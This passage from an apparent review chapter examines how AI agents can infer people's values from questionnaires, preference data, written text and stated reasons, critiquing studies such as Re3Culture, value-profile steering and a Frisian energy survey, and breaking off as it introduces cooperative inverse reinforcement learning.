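Researchers can instead make people choose between values. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people sort 140 moral statements into nine columns by priority, with room for only eight statements in the top column. Participants couldn't rate everything as important, but they could still fill the top column with the eight statements that made them look best.

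### Comparing people from different cultures

Before comparing the scores of two countries, researchers need to know whether the questionnaire works the same way in both. This property is called measurement invariance. A simple model of one answer is

answer = a + b · v,

where *v* is how strongly the person holds the value, *b* is how much the answer rises as *v* rises, and *a* is the starting level. Psychologists test for invariance in three stages. Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same values in each country. Metric invariance means that *b* is also the same, so researchers can compare how values relate to other things, such as recycling. Scalar invariance means that *a* is the same too, and researchers need this to compare averages.

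Suppose good manners in one country lead everybody to answer half a point higher when an item describes someone who never annoys people. The country's average for conformity will rise even if its residents value conformity no more than people elsewhere. Centring won't fully correct this, because the extra half-point affects only one item rather than all of them.

*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reviews studies of the 21-item version that used data from the European Social Survey. Researchers could distinguish only seven values across countries, after merging some neighbouring ones. These seven had metric invariance but not scalar invariance, so comparisons of national averages may not be meaningful.

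*The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the revised version on 9,590 people in China and found that it measured the nineteen values consistently. This supports using it within China but does not show whether researchers can compare Chinese averages with German ones.

### From a general profile to a particular situation

A valid score may still not predict behavior well. In Epstein and colleagues' study of X, even the posts that people liked or shared matched their stated values only moderately. At correlations of that size, roughly 57 to 64 of every 100 pairs of values are in the same order in the ranking based on people's stated values and the ranking based on those posts.

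In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person's general value profile predicts what they prioritize in specific situations. Their dataset, Re3Culture, covers China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They report more than 700 participants in the abstract and 924 in their detailed tables. Everyone completed the 21-item PVQ, and those who also answered open questions answered an average of about 13.

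The researchers used a language model to select questions whose answers depend on values. Most of the questions came from chatbot logs and existing datasets. Participants answered a question only if they rated it at least 4 out of 5 for importance in their culture, for distinctiveness and for plausibility. They chose the relevant values from a list of up to 12, to which they could add their own, then ranked them and wrote an answer. They did this once for their own view and once for what they thought their community expected.

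A participant's own ranking of values could differ a great deal from the ranking they reported for their community. One participant from Singapore considered whether a person should stay in the background and avoid the spotlight, and ranked modesty first when reporting what the community expects. Their own ranking began with rewarding competence and did not include modesty.

To compare these rankings with the questionnaire, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 assign each chosen value to one of Schwartz's ten. They then checked how often the person's PVQ profile put pairs of values in the same order as the person had for that situation. The orders matched about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The profiles of people with very different questionnaire answers matched less often, so a person's own profile did contain some information about their priorities.

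Priorities also changed with the topic. On questions about law, rights and social justice, conformity received 20.1% of the emphasis participants gave to all ten values, and self-direction received 15.3%. On questions about personal life choices, self-direction received 36.1% and conformity 11.5%. No fixed ranking of the two values could fit both topics. However, the list of values participants chose from varied by question, which may explain some of this shift.

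The 53% figure probably understates how much a general profile can predict. The researchers used the short PVQ, which had an average alpha of 0.57, and errors in measuring the profile push the result towards 50%, as do mistakes by GPT-5.4. The most frequent entry in the researchers' catalogue of values, "maintaining social harmony and stability", could reasonably count as security or conformity, but the model had to pick one. Yao and colleagues describe how the model did this but don't report its accuracy.

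The test was also narrow. It compared only the value a person ranked first with the others that person had chosen, and people chose fewer than three on average. Suppose Jonas scores low on tradition and never chooses it. His profile correctly predicted this, but the test doesn't count that prediction. On the other hand, participants only described their priorities in writing, and a profile might predict how they act even less well.

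### Differences within a culture, and simulated respondents

Re3Culture provides evidence against using a national average in place of individual profiles, because it found that demographic groups within one culture differ almost as much as cultures do. Yao and colleagues compared the average centred profiles of different groups by taking the difference on each of the ten values and averaging those differences. On a scale where answers run from 0 to 5, the result was 0.354 between cultures and 0.306 between groups within one culture, defined by age, gender, region or ethnicity.

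Some of that 0.306 may be due to chance, because the average of a small group varies more from sample to sample. The researchers partly addressed this by drawing random subsets of each national sample, which resembled the full sample more closely than the demographic groups did. But the smallest subset was a fifth of the sample, about 37 people in Japan, and some demographic groups may have been smaller. The comparison between cultures also assumes that the questionnaire measures values the same way in all four countries, which the European results give reason to doubt.

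Another shortcut is to have language models answer in place of people. Yao and colleagues tested recent general models (including GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6), models developed in the region, and versions of Qwen they had trained on data about each culture. They told the models to answer without a persona, to answer as people in the target culture would, or to play one respondent with a given demographic profile.

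Instructions to simulate a culture or a demographic profile brought the Schwartz scores closer to the human ones, but random subsets of real participants still matched the full sample more closely. The instructions did not consistently help on open questions. A developer who checked the simulation only against questionnaire data could therefore overestimate how well it would reproduce people's priorities in specific situations.

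The errors also followed a pattern. In nearly all the cultures, simulated respondents' answers were closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what participants valued themselves. They tended to resemble adults under 45 more than older ones, and in Singapore they were closer to Chinese, Indian and Malay participants than to smaller groups such as Eurasians. A council that used simulated respondents in place of residents would get the common view of the local culture and might miss the people who disagree with it.

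Simulated respondents also varied less across demographic profiles than real groups did. This may be partly because the researchers ran each profile only once, at a setting that makes a model's answers less random, while sampling error made the averages of human groups look more different. But running a model more times is not equivalent to recruiting more people. When Zheng and colleagues had twelve language models rank their 140 statements repeatedly, some models produced nearly the same order every time. They also found that a model could match the human participants well overall but poorly on particular groups of values.

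Simulations can still help find confusing questions before a survey begins. But a simulated Jonas is a guess based on what is already known about people like him, and the reason for giving him a questionnaire is to find out how he differs from them.

### Why a preferred reply is weak evidence of values

Developers of language models often collect a different kind of evidence by showing people two replies and recording which one they prefer. Yao and colleagues examined this practice using PRISM, an existing dataset in which people from many countries talked to language models, chose between replies and explained their choices. They selected 200 users and kept only conversations about values or controversial subjects.

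GPT-5.4 sorted the stated reasons in 775 of these conversations into categories, and one conversation could contain several reasons. Only 11.4% of the conversations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness, 29.5% factual content and 17.4% fluency. The share mentioning values did not rise steadily as the two replies differed more in the values they expressed. It was 5.7% in the quarter of cases with the most similar replies, 15.5% and 13.9% in the next two quarters, and 10.4% in the quarter with the most different replies.

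People don't always mention everything that influences them, and they may call a reply helpful partly because it fits their values. The true influence of values could therefore be larger than 11.4%. But a developer who treats every preferred reply as a sign of shared values will often be wrong, because people also prefer replies that are clear and accurate.

People can also give the same answer while prioritising different values. Two participants in Singapore considered whether neighbours should put pressure on people to keep their air conditioning at 25°C during a heatwave. Both said it should be a personal choice, but one prioritised educating people with facts and using resources wisely, while the other prioritised freedom and voluntary participation. An agent given only their answer might predict that they would agree about a campaign to inform residents of the energy they waste, but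 the first participant would probably welcome it more.

Yao and colleagues recommend asking people to state their priorities for the specific situation. A language model judged 95.3% of their participants' answers to be consistent with the values they had ranked. This fell to 84.5% when the researchers swapped the top two values. The order therefore carried some information, although participants ranked the values before writing their answers and were told to follow that ranking.

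### Steering a language model with a value profile

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) are more optimistic about general profiles. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, they argue that because values are stable across situations, a profile can guide advice on problems the person has never mentioned. They chose 152 very different profiles from the answers of 959 US adults to the 57-item PVQ. They also had a language model write 1,501 scenarios in which someone asks for advice about a conflict between two values.

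Giving the model all nineteen scores each time could obscure the relevant ones, so another language model first rates each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1. The program multiplies each rating by the person's centred score for that value and selects the two values with the highest products. It then instructs the model to emphasize those two values and to play down up to two relevant values on which the person scored below their own average.

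Poole and Jahanbakhsh also combined these instructions with two ways of altering the model itself. The first, activation steering, adds numbers associated with each target value to the model's internal calculations while the model writes. For the second, they trained a small add-on for each value, using pairs of replies in which only one expressed the value strongly.

The researchers tested these methods on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. A language model rated how strongly each reply expressed the relevant values, and they calculated the rank correlation between those ratings and the person's profile. Another model rated how logical the advice was.

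| What the model received | Match with profile (−1 to 1) | Logical quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Selected values and activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and trained add-ons | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic information made almost no difference, which fits the Re3Culture finding that a general description of a group is a poor substitute for its members. Selecting relevant values worked better than supplying the whole profile, including on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The methods worked less well for people who put power, status and achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect these values conflict with the cautious, considerate manner that developers train into models.

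Human readers noticed a smaller change. In one study, 51 participants rated how visible the selected values were on a six-point scale, and personalized replies scored only 0.19 points higher than ordinary ones (4.62 against 4.44). In another study, 52 people rated the logic of the replies. Replies from the model with trained add-ons scored 3.88, compared with 4.10 for ordinary replies, which is a smaller loss of quality than the automatic judge's scores showed.

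The main weakness is that Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured success by scoring each reply against the person's questionnaire profile, without asking the 152 people whether the advice suited them. They explain that users' judgements mix agreement on values with other qualities of a reply, and the PRISM analysis supports this. But their results then show only that a model can follow a profile, not that the profile describes what the person cares about in that situation. Yao and colleagues found an accuracy of 53% on that second question.

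Suppose Jonas asks this system which boiler to buy, and it rates universalism and security as fully relevant. Multiplying these ratings by his centred scores gives 0.9 for universalism and −0.1 for security, so the model will emphasize the climate and play down security. If Jonas is the parent who is afraid of gas leaks and forgets to mention it, the advice will pass over his biggest worry even though it matches his profile very well.

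The two papers do not directly contradict each other, because Poole and Jahanbakhsh used the longer and more reliable questionnaire, in another country, and did not try to predict anyone's choices. To test whether their method helps, researchers could give people advice based on either their own profile or a stranger's, without saying which, and ask some weeks later whether they were glad they had followed it.

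### What a general profile is good for

Schwartz allows that a person's priorities in a given situation may vary around their general ones. A profile can therefore describe Jonas accurately on average and still predict his next decision poorly. This matters less in studies of thousands of people, where much of the variation cancels out. Researchers can use profiles to learn how values change with age, or which values correlate with support for a policy, without knowing what any one respondent will do.

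For an agent serving one household, the profile is at best a weak starting point. When the household bought its efficient fridge, the agent's confidence that sustainability came first rose from 0.50 to 0.73. If a questionnaire had pointed to sustainability, and we assumed the 53% accuracy found in Re3Culture, the agent would have started at 0.53 and reached 0.75, with most of the increase coming from the purchase. However, the profile is available before the first purchase and covers values that no purchase has yet tested.

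Schwartz says that researchers can also measure values in a specific context, such as work or family, by changing the questionnaire's instructions. For example, Maria and Jonas could rate how important each value is to them when they choose how to heat their home. In Re3Culture, the priorities of people from the same culture were most alike when the questions were on the same topic. This suggests that what an agent learns about heating may carry over better to insulation than to a job offer. If Jonas's answers about heating put security well above universalism, the agent should follow those answers rather than his general profile.

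## Reading values from text and stated reasons

An agent can learn little about what Jonas wants in a car from a questionnaire about heating, so he would have to fill in another one when the family next needed a car. But he may already have explained himself in writing, perhaps in a comment on the council's energy plans or an email to a heating installer. An agent can read these without taking up his time. They may also contain his reasons, which neither a purchase nor a rating on a six-point scale records. To use them, the agent has to recognize the values behind his words and decide how far to trust them when they don't fit what he chose.

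### From word lists to language models

The oldest method is to list words for each value and count how often they appear in a text. Liscio and colleagues cite the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which accompanies Moral Foundations Theory, as an example. Anyone can inspect such a list and see why a text received its score. But this method can miss a value expressed in other words. If the list for security contains "safe", "danger" and "protect", Jonas scores zero for writing "I don't want gas in a house where the children sleep", while a remark that his money is safe in the bank counts towards security.

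Researchers extended the lists, partly by automatic means, and then turned to word embeddings, which convert words into numbers much as Axies does with whole opinions. With embeddings, a text can score on a value without using any word on the list, as long as its words are similar in meaning to those listed. Later researchers trained classifiers instead. People label the values expressed in thousands of texts, and a program learns to predict the labels. Many of these classifiers build on BERT, an early language model that processes each word in the context of the whole sentence. With enough labelled examples, such a classifier could learn that Jonas's sentence is about safety.

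Large language models can do the task without labelled examples if the prompt defines the values. *EAVIT* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a public collection of short arguments, such as a case for banning human cloning, using a list of 20 values based on Schwartz's theory. It measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported values that are correct) with recall (the share of correct values that are reported). A perfect score is 1.

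| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| BERT, trained on labelled arguments | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, with all the definitions in one prompt | 0.52 |
| Best entry in a 2023 competition, combining several trained models | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, asked about one value at a time and told to reason first | 0.58 |
| EAVIT, combining a trained Llama 2 model with GPT-4o | 0.69 |

EAVIT's smaller model reads each argument five times. The program accepts the values that appear in most of the readings and passes only the doubtful ones to GPT-4o, together with their definitions. On average, GPT-4o considers 3.3 values instead of 20. This saves money and avoids an error that Zhu and colleagues found when they put all the definitions into one prompt, where the models tended to pick values from the beginning and end of the list. An agent with that bias might infer that Jonas cares about security partly because of where "security"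 appeared in its instructions.

### How well models read values in 2026

Most arguments state a position and defend it, but much of what people write is less direct. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested how well models identify which of Schwartz's nineteen narrower values, if any, are expressed in single sentences from English news articles and political manifestos. About half of the 14,569 sentences expressed none of these values.

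DeBERTa, a small model that Yeste and Rosso trained on 44,758 labelled sentences, achieved the best F1, 0.314, averaged over the nineteen values with rare and common values weighted equally. None of the three large language models they tested scored above 0.241. Those models were no longer new in 2026 and received no labelled examples, so their scores are a lower bound on what language models can do, and newer ones may do considerably better. The scores also aren't comparable with EAVIT's, because the texts and labels differ. Still, no model in any condition reached 0.18 for humility, freedom of thought or not upsetting people.

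Yeste and Rosso also tested whether extra information would help. Providing the whole article raised the trained model's score from 0.260 to 0.285 but lowered the scores of all three language models. Adding short explanations of the values helped every model. The trained model did almost as well with randomly chosen explanations as with relevant ones, so it seems to have benefited from seeing any description of the values during training. Gemma, the only language model in this test, gained reliably only from relevant explanations.

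The explanations could also mislead. In one article, a minister argued that a country needed immigration to sustain its living standards. The trained model first labelled this as caring for people close to you, then corrected it to the safety of society when given the full article and an explanation of that value. In the same article, a commissioner conceded that officials had to handle irregular arrivals better. The model had correctly labelled this as obeying rules, but when given the same explanation, it wrongly added the safety of society. When explanations changed the set of values a model assigned to a sentence, 23% of the changes made the set exactly right and 20% made a correct set wrong.

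Averaging over a thousand people cancels out most random misreadings, as it does random errors in questionnaires, but not errors that lean in one direction. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models for such errors, using 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. Each model was asked to list the three values that best fit each text, in order. One model was excluded because its answers were often unusable. The first answer from the others was right 68% of the time, and the right value was among the three 89% of the time.

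| Value in the text | Value the models often named instead | How often | The reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

The models' most common error was to mistake universalism for benevolence. If a resident wrote that every village should have the same right to cheap power, a model making this error would interpret the statement as only kindness to the neighbours. A council that relied on the model would underestimate how many residents were demanding justice. Across all the texts, the models overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0.

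The models also differed in the errors they made. One version of Qwen labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while such errors were mostly small for Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate model. If a council switched models between two consultations, that alone might make its residents' priorities appear to have changed.

These results probably overstate how well the models would handle ordinary comments. Chetvergov and colleagues kept only texts on which two other models had agreed about the main value, which excluded most of the candidates and favoured clear cases. Even for these texts, two annotators working independently chose the same value only 62% of the time. Gemma-4-26B matched the reference labels more often than individual annotators did (86% versus 78%), but models had supplied those labels, so this doesn't show that Gemma reads values better than people do. An agent could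 sensibly keep two or three candidate values for a remark instead of choosing one.

### Why a classifier fails on a new topic

People express the same value differently depending on the subject. Liscio points out that safety means seat belts and speed limits in a discussion of driving, but masks and distancing in a discussion of a pandemic. A classifier that has learned to recognize safety from one set of words may not recognize it in the other.

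Liscio measured this problem with about 35,000 tweets on seven topics, including the Black Lives Matter movement, protests in Baltimore and the relief effort after Hurricane Sandy. Annotators had labelled the tweets with the virtues and vices of Moral Foundations Theory. He trained BERT on various combinations of topics and tested it on each topic in turn. When he trained it on six topics and tested it on other tweets about the same six, the average F1 was 0.66. These are the averages for the seventh topic:

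| Training data | F1 on the seventh topic |
|---|---|
| The six other topics | 0.45 |
| The seventh topic only | 0.47 |
| The six others, then the seventh | 0.54 |

A classifier that had seen only one topic did much worse, with an F1 of 0.31 on the other six.

To see what the classifiers had learned, Liscio used a method that removes words from a tweet and records how the prediction changes. "Equality" was strong evidence of fairness in tweets about both Black Lives Matter and the rival slogan All Lives Matter. "Treason" strongly suggested betrayal in the Black Lives Matter tweets but hardly mattered in the All Lives Matter tweets. "Embarrassing" pointed to degradation in tweets about the Baltimore protests but not in tweets about the hurricane. So even when a word appears in both topics, what a classifier learned about it from one may be wrong for the other.

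A fairly small amount of labelled data from the new topic can remedy this. A classifier first trained on six topics needed only a tenth of the seventh topic's labelled tweets to do as well as one trained from scratch on nine-tenths of them. But training it on most of the seventh topic's tweets lowered its F1 on the original six from 0.66 to 0.55. A municipality that adapts a classifier to its energy consultation should therefore test it again before using it for anything else.

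### Who loses when the data are thin

When classifiers trained on one topic were applied to others, their most common error was labeling a tweet that expressed a moral value as expressing none, which made up 42% of their errors. If a group of residents expresses its concerns in ways that are rare in the training data, the agent may miss those concerns rather than misinterpret them, and the group would then appear to the council not to care. Liscio warns that extra training can raise a classifier's average score and still leave critical mistakes, especially when the new topic concerns minority groups.

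Labelling can also remove a minority's point of view. Annotators often disagreed about the tweets, and the training data kept a value only if at least half of them had chosen it. In more than half of the cases counted as classifier errors, at least one annotator had given the same answer as the classifier. Some of those annotators may have been careless, but others may have known what a phrase meant in the community that used it, and a majority vote doesn't distinguish between them.

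Rare values cause a related problem. Zhu and colleagues had only about 5,400 labelled arguments for training and few examples of some values, so they had a language model write about 8,000 more. This makes the data more balanced, but the new examples are a language model's guess at how people with an uncommon value would argue, and the guess may be wrong. Yeste and Rosso advise against using value detection to profile individuals or moderate what they write, since errors would do the most harm to people with minority or contested positions. Their advice is appropriate for a system with an F1 of 0.314. If an agent for a single household reads values from text, it should at least show the person what it has inferred.

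### Points and reasons in Súdwest-Fryslân

A text is more informative when the agent also knows which choice it explains. The energy survey in Súdwest-Fryslân collected both choices and written reasons. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, which the organizers had developed with 45 residents. Participants could then write a reason for any policy they had given points to, and 876 of them did so at least once, writing 3,229 reasons in all.

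Four annotators found 18 values in these reasons. Liscio and colleagues used the five most frequent in their experiments: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership (somebody taking clear charge), cooperation, and residents' self-determination. To connect these values to the policy options, they built a value-option matrix, a table with a 1 where a value is relevant to an option and a 0 where it isn't. Every participant began with the same matrix, where a value was relevant to an option if at least 20 reasons for that option mentioned it.

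A value's score is the sum of the points a participant gave to the options marked 1 for that value. In the paper's example, the participant divides the points as (10, 20, 30, 20, 0, 20).

| | Municipality leads | Residents do it themselves | Market decides | A few large sites | Energy storage | Major energy supplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 | |
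| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

For nature and landscape, the calculation is 10 + 20 + 20 + 0 + 20 = 70, leaving out the 30 points for the market. The participant's estimated order is cost-effectiveness, cooperation, nature and landscape, leadership, and then self-determination.

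The matrix fixes much of the result before participants allocate any points. Cost-effectiveness has a 1 in every column, so it scores 100 for everybody. Cooperation is relevant to every option that leadership is relevant to, and to one more, so leadership can never rank above cooperation. For the same reason, self-determination can never rank above nature and landscape. The first two options have a 1 for every value, so points given to them raise all five scores equally without changing their order. On average, participants gave those two options just over half of their points.

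A yes-or-no entry also hides large differences in how often a value appears. Annotators found self-determination 305 times in the reasons for letting residents do it themselves, and nature and landscape 29 times, yet both get a 1. If the matrix recorded proportions, self-determination would receive about half the credit for that option. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that other starting matrices would be equally valid and suggest several sources for them, such as people's own reports of their priorities.

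### How a stated reason changes the matrix

The researchers' main method for combining the two kinds of evidence assumes that reasons are more reliable than choices. It starts with the ranking from the participant's points and checks it against their stated reasons. If a participant cites one value as the reason for an option but the ranking puts another value higher, the method treats the higher value as irrelevant to that option for that participant. It changes the matching 1 in the participant's own matrix to a 0 and recalculates the scores.

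Suppose the participant in the example says they gave 20 points to a few large sites because the rest of the countryside would stay open. This reason concerns nature and landscape, which had ranked below cost-effectiveness and cooperation based on the points, so the program removes cost-effectiveness from that option (cooperation already had a 0 there). The participant then says they gave 20 points to becoming a major supplier because clean power from the region could replace coal. The program removes both cost-effectiveness and cooperation from that option.

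| Value | Points alone | After the first reason | After both reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Two sentences have moved nature and landscape from third place to first without changing its score, because the method can only lower the scores of values that the participant didn't mention. It takes the absence of a value from the participant's answer as evidence that the value matters less to them. That is reasonable if people list everything that influenced them, but someone typing into a survey box may give only the first good reason that comes to mind.

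Liscio and colleagues tried three other ways of using the reasons. The simplest ignores the points and counts how often a participant mentions each value. The second uses reasons only to break ties. If leadership and cooperation both score 80 and the participant has mentioned only cooperation, cooperation goes first. The third compares the reasons a participant gives for different options. Someone who supports municipal control because of leadership, and action by residents because of self-determination, has put each value first once. The program resolves this conflict by treating each value as relevant only to the option it was used to explain. The combined method applies this comparison first, then the correction from the earlier example, then the tie-break.

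### What two judges made of the estimates

The survey had ended, so the researchers couldn't ask participants whether the rankings were right. Instead, they recruited two judges who knew the survey and gave them pairs of values on which the methods disagreed. For each pair, the judges read the participant's points and reasons, without seeing the programs' estimates. They then said which value the participant put first, that the two were equal, or that they couldn't tell.

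The combined method matched the judges 2.64 times as often as the points alone did, counting only comparisons on which the judges agreed. The two judges answered 269 questions in common and gave the same answer to 122 of them, or 45%. Their kappa was 0.247, where 0 would mean chance agreement. If two informed readers can't agree on what a resident puts first, the resident's points and reasons often don't contain enough information to settle it.

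The method based on points was also easy to beat because it put cost-effectiveness first for everybody. The judges would have had to ignore the reasons in front of them to agree with it consistently. Counting the values in the reasons, without using the points, did nearly as well as the combined method. Choices may add little once a person has explained them, or, which seems at least as likely, this matrix may have failed to capture the information in the choices, given that half the points had no effect on the order. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

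For example, averaged over the participants, leadership came at the bottom of the rankings based on points, roughly level with self-determination, but first in the rankings based on reasons. Most mentions of leadership concerned municipal control, the most popular option, but points for that option couldn't raise leadership above any other value. A council would therefore be at least partly mistaken to read the difference as a conflict between what residents choose and what they say.

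A deeper problem with using judges is that they learned about each participant mainly by reading the reasons, so it isn't surprising that they agreed with methods that rely on reasons. Their answers show how an outsider would interpret what the participant wrote, which can be useful. But if the participant wrote something misleading, it will mislead the judges and the program in the same way.

The method works worst for the 500 of 1,376 participants who wrote nothing, because their choices can be interpreted only through the starting matrix, which comes from what other people wrote. A resident who gave all 100 points to letting residents do it themselves and left the box empty would get a five-way tie. Participants also had no box for explaining why they gave an option no points. Someone who gave no points to large sites because the sites would ruin the view could mention the landscape only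 when explaining their support for another option.

### Asking the most inconsistent people first

When someone's points and reasons conflict, the program might have misread the reasons, or the person might be inconsistent. Asking the person helps in either case, but a council can't talk to everyone. Liscio and colleagues proposed starting with the participants whose two rankings differed most. They reasoned that these people would reveal the program's worst mistakes, and that correcting those would improve its reading of everyone else's reasons.

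They measured the difference between each participant's two rankings with the Kemeny distance, which compares the rankings on every pair of values. A pair adds 2 if the rankings put it in opposite orders, and 1 if only one of them treats it as a tie. Five values make ten pairs, so the largest possible distance is 20. The average distance was 8.0, equivalent to four of the ten pairs being in opposite orders.

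The experiment simulated the conversations. The researchers first trained a Dutch language model to recognize the five values, using the reasons given by 10% of the participants. In each round, the program selected 39 more people and received the annotators' existing labels for their reasons, in place of corrections from the people themselves. The researchers compared this strategy with choosing participants at random and with choosing the reasons the model was least certain about.

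All three approaches improved at about the same rate, and asking the most inconsistent people first brought no clear benefit. The distance measure may be one cause. If a participant's reasons mention none of the five values, all five are tied in the ranking based on reasons. If the points give a full order, every pair then adds 1 and the distance is 10, which is above average even though the participant has contradicted nothing. Liscio and colleagues found that their strategy selected people who had written fewer reasons than usual. A better strategy would give priority to people who had stated a reason that conflicted with their choices, and leave out those who had only written little.

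The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much a classifier's errors matter. When the researchers replaced the annotators' labels with those of the fully trained model, which had an F1 of 0.64, participants' final rankings changed by an average distance of 1.88, slightly less than reversing one pair. The gap of 8.0 between choices and reasons is more than four times as large. The matrix and the ties inflate that gap, but which kind of evidence the agent relies on probably still matters more in this survey than whether it reads every sentence correctly.

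### Should reasons outrank choices?

Liscio and colleagues trust reasons more because of Scheffler's account, which holds that someone who values a thing is disposed to treat it as a reason when deciding. They infer that if a person's values shaped a choice through deliberation, those values will appear in the explanation. This inference also depends on two assumptions that Scheffler's account doesn't supply, that the person deliberated about this particular choice and that they report the deliberation fairly completely and honestly.

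In *The emotional dog and its rational tail* (2001), Haidt challenged the assumption that people deliberate, arguing that they usually reach a conclusion by intuition and then reason to justify it. A resident might dislike large sites at first sight, give the points to storage, and only then look for an argument. The written reason would be sincere, but it would not have caused the choice.

People can also replace their real reason with a more respectable one, sometimes without realizing it. Suppose a resident supports storage because it would keep wind turbines away from her house, but when asked why, she writes that storage is a good use of public money. An agent that counts reasons would conclude that she values cost-effectiveness, and would wrongly predict that she'd support a very cheap wind farm at the end of her road. Her allocation of points is better evidence than her explanation,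 provided the agent can work out what the options have in common from her point of view.

Text still has some value as evidence despite both objections. Haidt also helped to develop Moral Foundations Theory, which researchers use to detect values in what people write. Even if people invent their arguments after making a judgment, those arguments may still reflect the intuitions behind it. Someone who instinctively thinks about fairness is likely to give an argument about fairness. But text is then the same kind of evidence as a purchase, with its own typical distortions, and an agent has no general reason to let it overrule all other evidence.

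Liscio and colleagues answer Haidt by limiting their claim to public participation, where deliberation helps make the results legitimate. This is a good reply for a council, because officials can answer a reason in public, and a resident can fairly complain if they ignore what she wrote in favour of a motive they have guessed. However, it changes the question from what residents value to which of their considerations should count in a public decision, so it doesn't support the claim that stated reasons reveal a person's actual priorities. An agent buying a boiler for one family can't use this defence, because it has no public process to legitimize.

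The value-action gap is the difference between the values people state and those their conduct suggests. It seems to be an argument for trusting actions. Liscio and colleagues list it as one possible cause of the conflicts they detected, but their survey can't measure it, because the points and the reasons are both things people said. Allocating points requires no sacrifice and commits nobody to anything, so the data don't show whether the residents who wrote about the landscape would have paid higher bills to protect it.

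When a person's real conduct differs from what they said, the agent needs to know why, because a rule that always favoured words or always favoured actions would fail some people. A tenant who writes passionately about the climate but has no solar panels may have a landlord who refuses to install them. In that case the words are the better guide, and the missing panels are no evidence of what the tenant values. If someone who can easily afford panels and owns an unshaded roof writes the same thing but never installs any, the agent should give the words less weight. A smoker who regrets every cigarette is giving in to temptation, and an agent that followed the conduct would buy more cigarettes.

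Researchers could test the priority of reasons over choices more directly than the Dutch experiment did. They could estimate two rankings of each resident's values, one from choices and one from reasons, and some months later present residents with a real decision, such as whether to join a local energy cooperative at a stated price. The ranking that predicted more decisions would have a better claim to priority in that setting, though accurate prediction alone wouldn't show whether it reflected values or temptations. The researchers could also show residents both rankings, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which they recognize as their own. Liscio and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, with participants correcting the estimated ranking themselves.

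Suppose Jonas wrote to the council that he was afraid of gas leaks and then bought a gas boiler. An agent would conclude that safety still came first for him if it trusted his stated reasons, but not if it trusted his actions. Perhaps his old boiler broke down in January and the installer couldn't fit a heat pump until April. In that case the purchase is weak evidence of how he ranks safety, and an agent that didn't know about the delay would do better to ask him than to choose between those conclusions.

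## Learning values by asking and assisting

An agent that asks Jonas about his gas boiler can choose its evidence. To find out whether he bought the boiler despite his fear of leaks, it can ask what he would have bought if the installer could have fitted a heat pump that week. An agent that only watched him might have to wait fifteen years for the next boiler to fail. Jonas can also deliberately inform the agent, for example by mentioning the installer's delay before it asks, or by cancelling something it ordered by mistake and explaining why.

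### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this kind of cooperation as a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward in every round,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where *s* is the situation, a_H is the person's action and a_R is the robot's. The symbol θ stands for whatever determines the person's reward function, such as the weights they give to different values. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each θ the person might have, and updates those probabilities as it sees what the person does.

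In ordinary IRL, the robot infers a person's reward function by passively observing their behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot should not adopt that function as its own, because a robot that watched people drink coffee in the morning would then try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always to maximize the person's reward, and it has to learn what the person's reward function is.

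They also object that IRL assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. Someone who makes coffee as quickly as possible teaches a robot less than someone who shows it where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate too long.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about office supplies to show that teaching a robot can be worth a small sacrifice. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. At the start, the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

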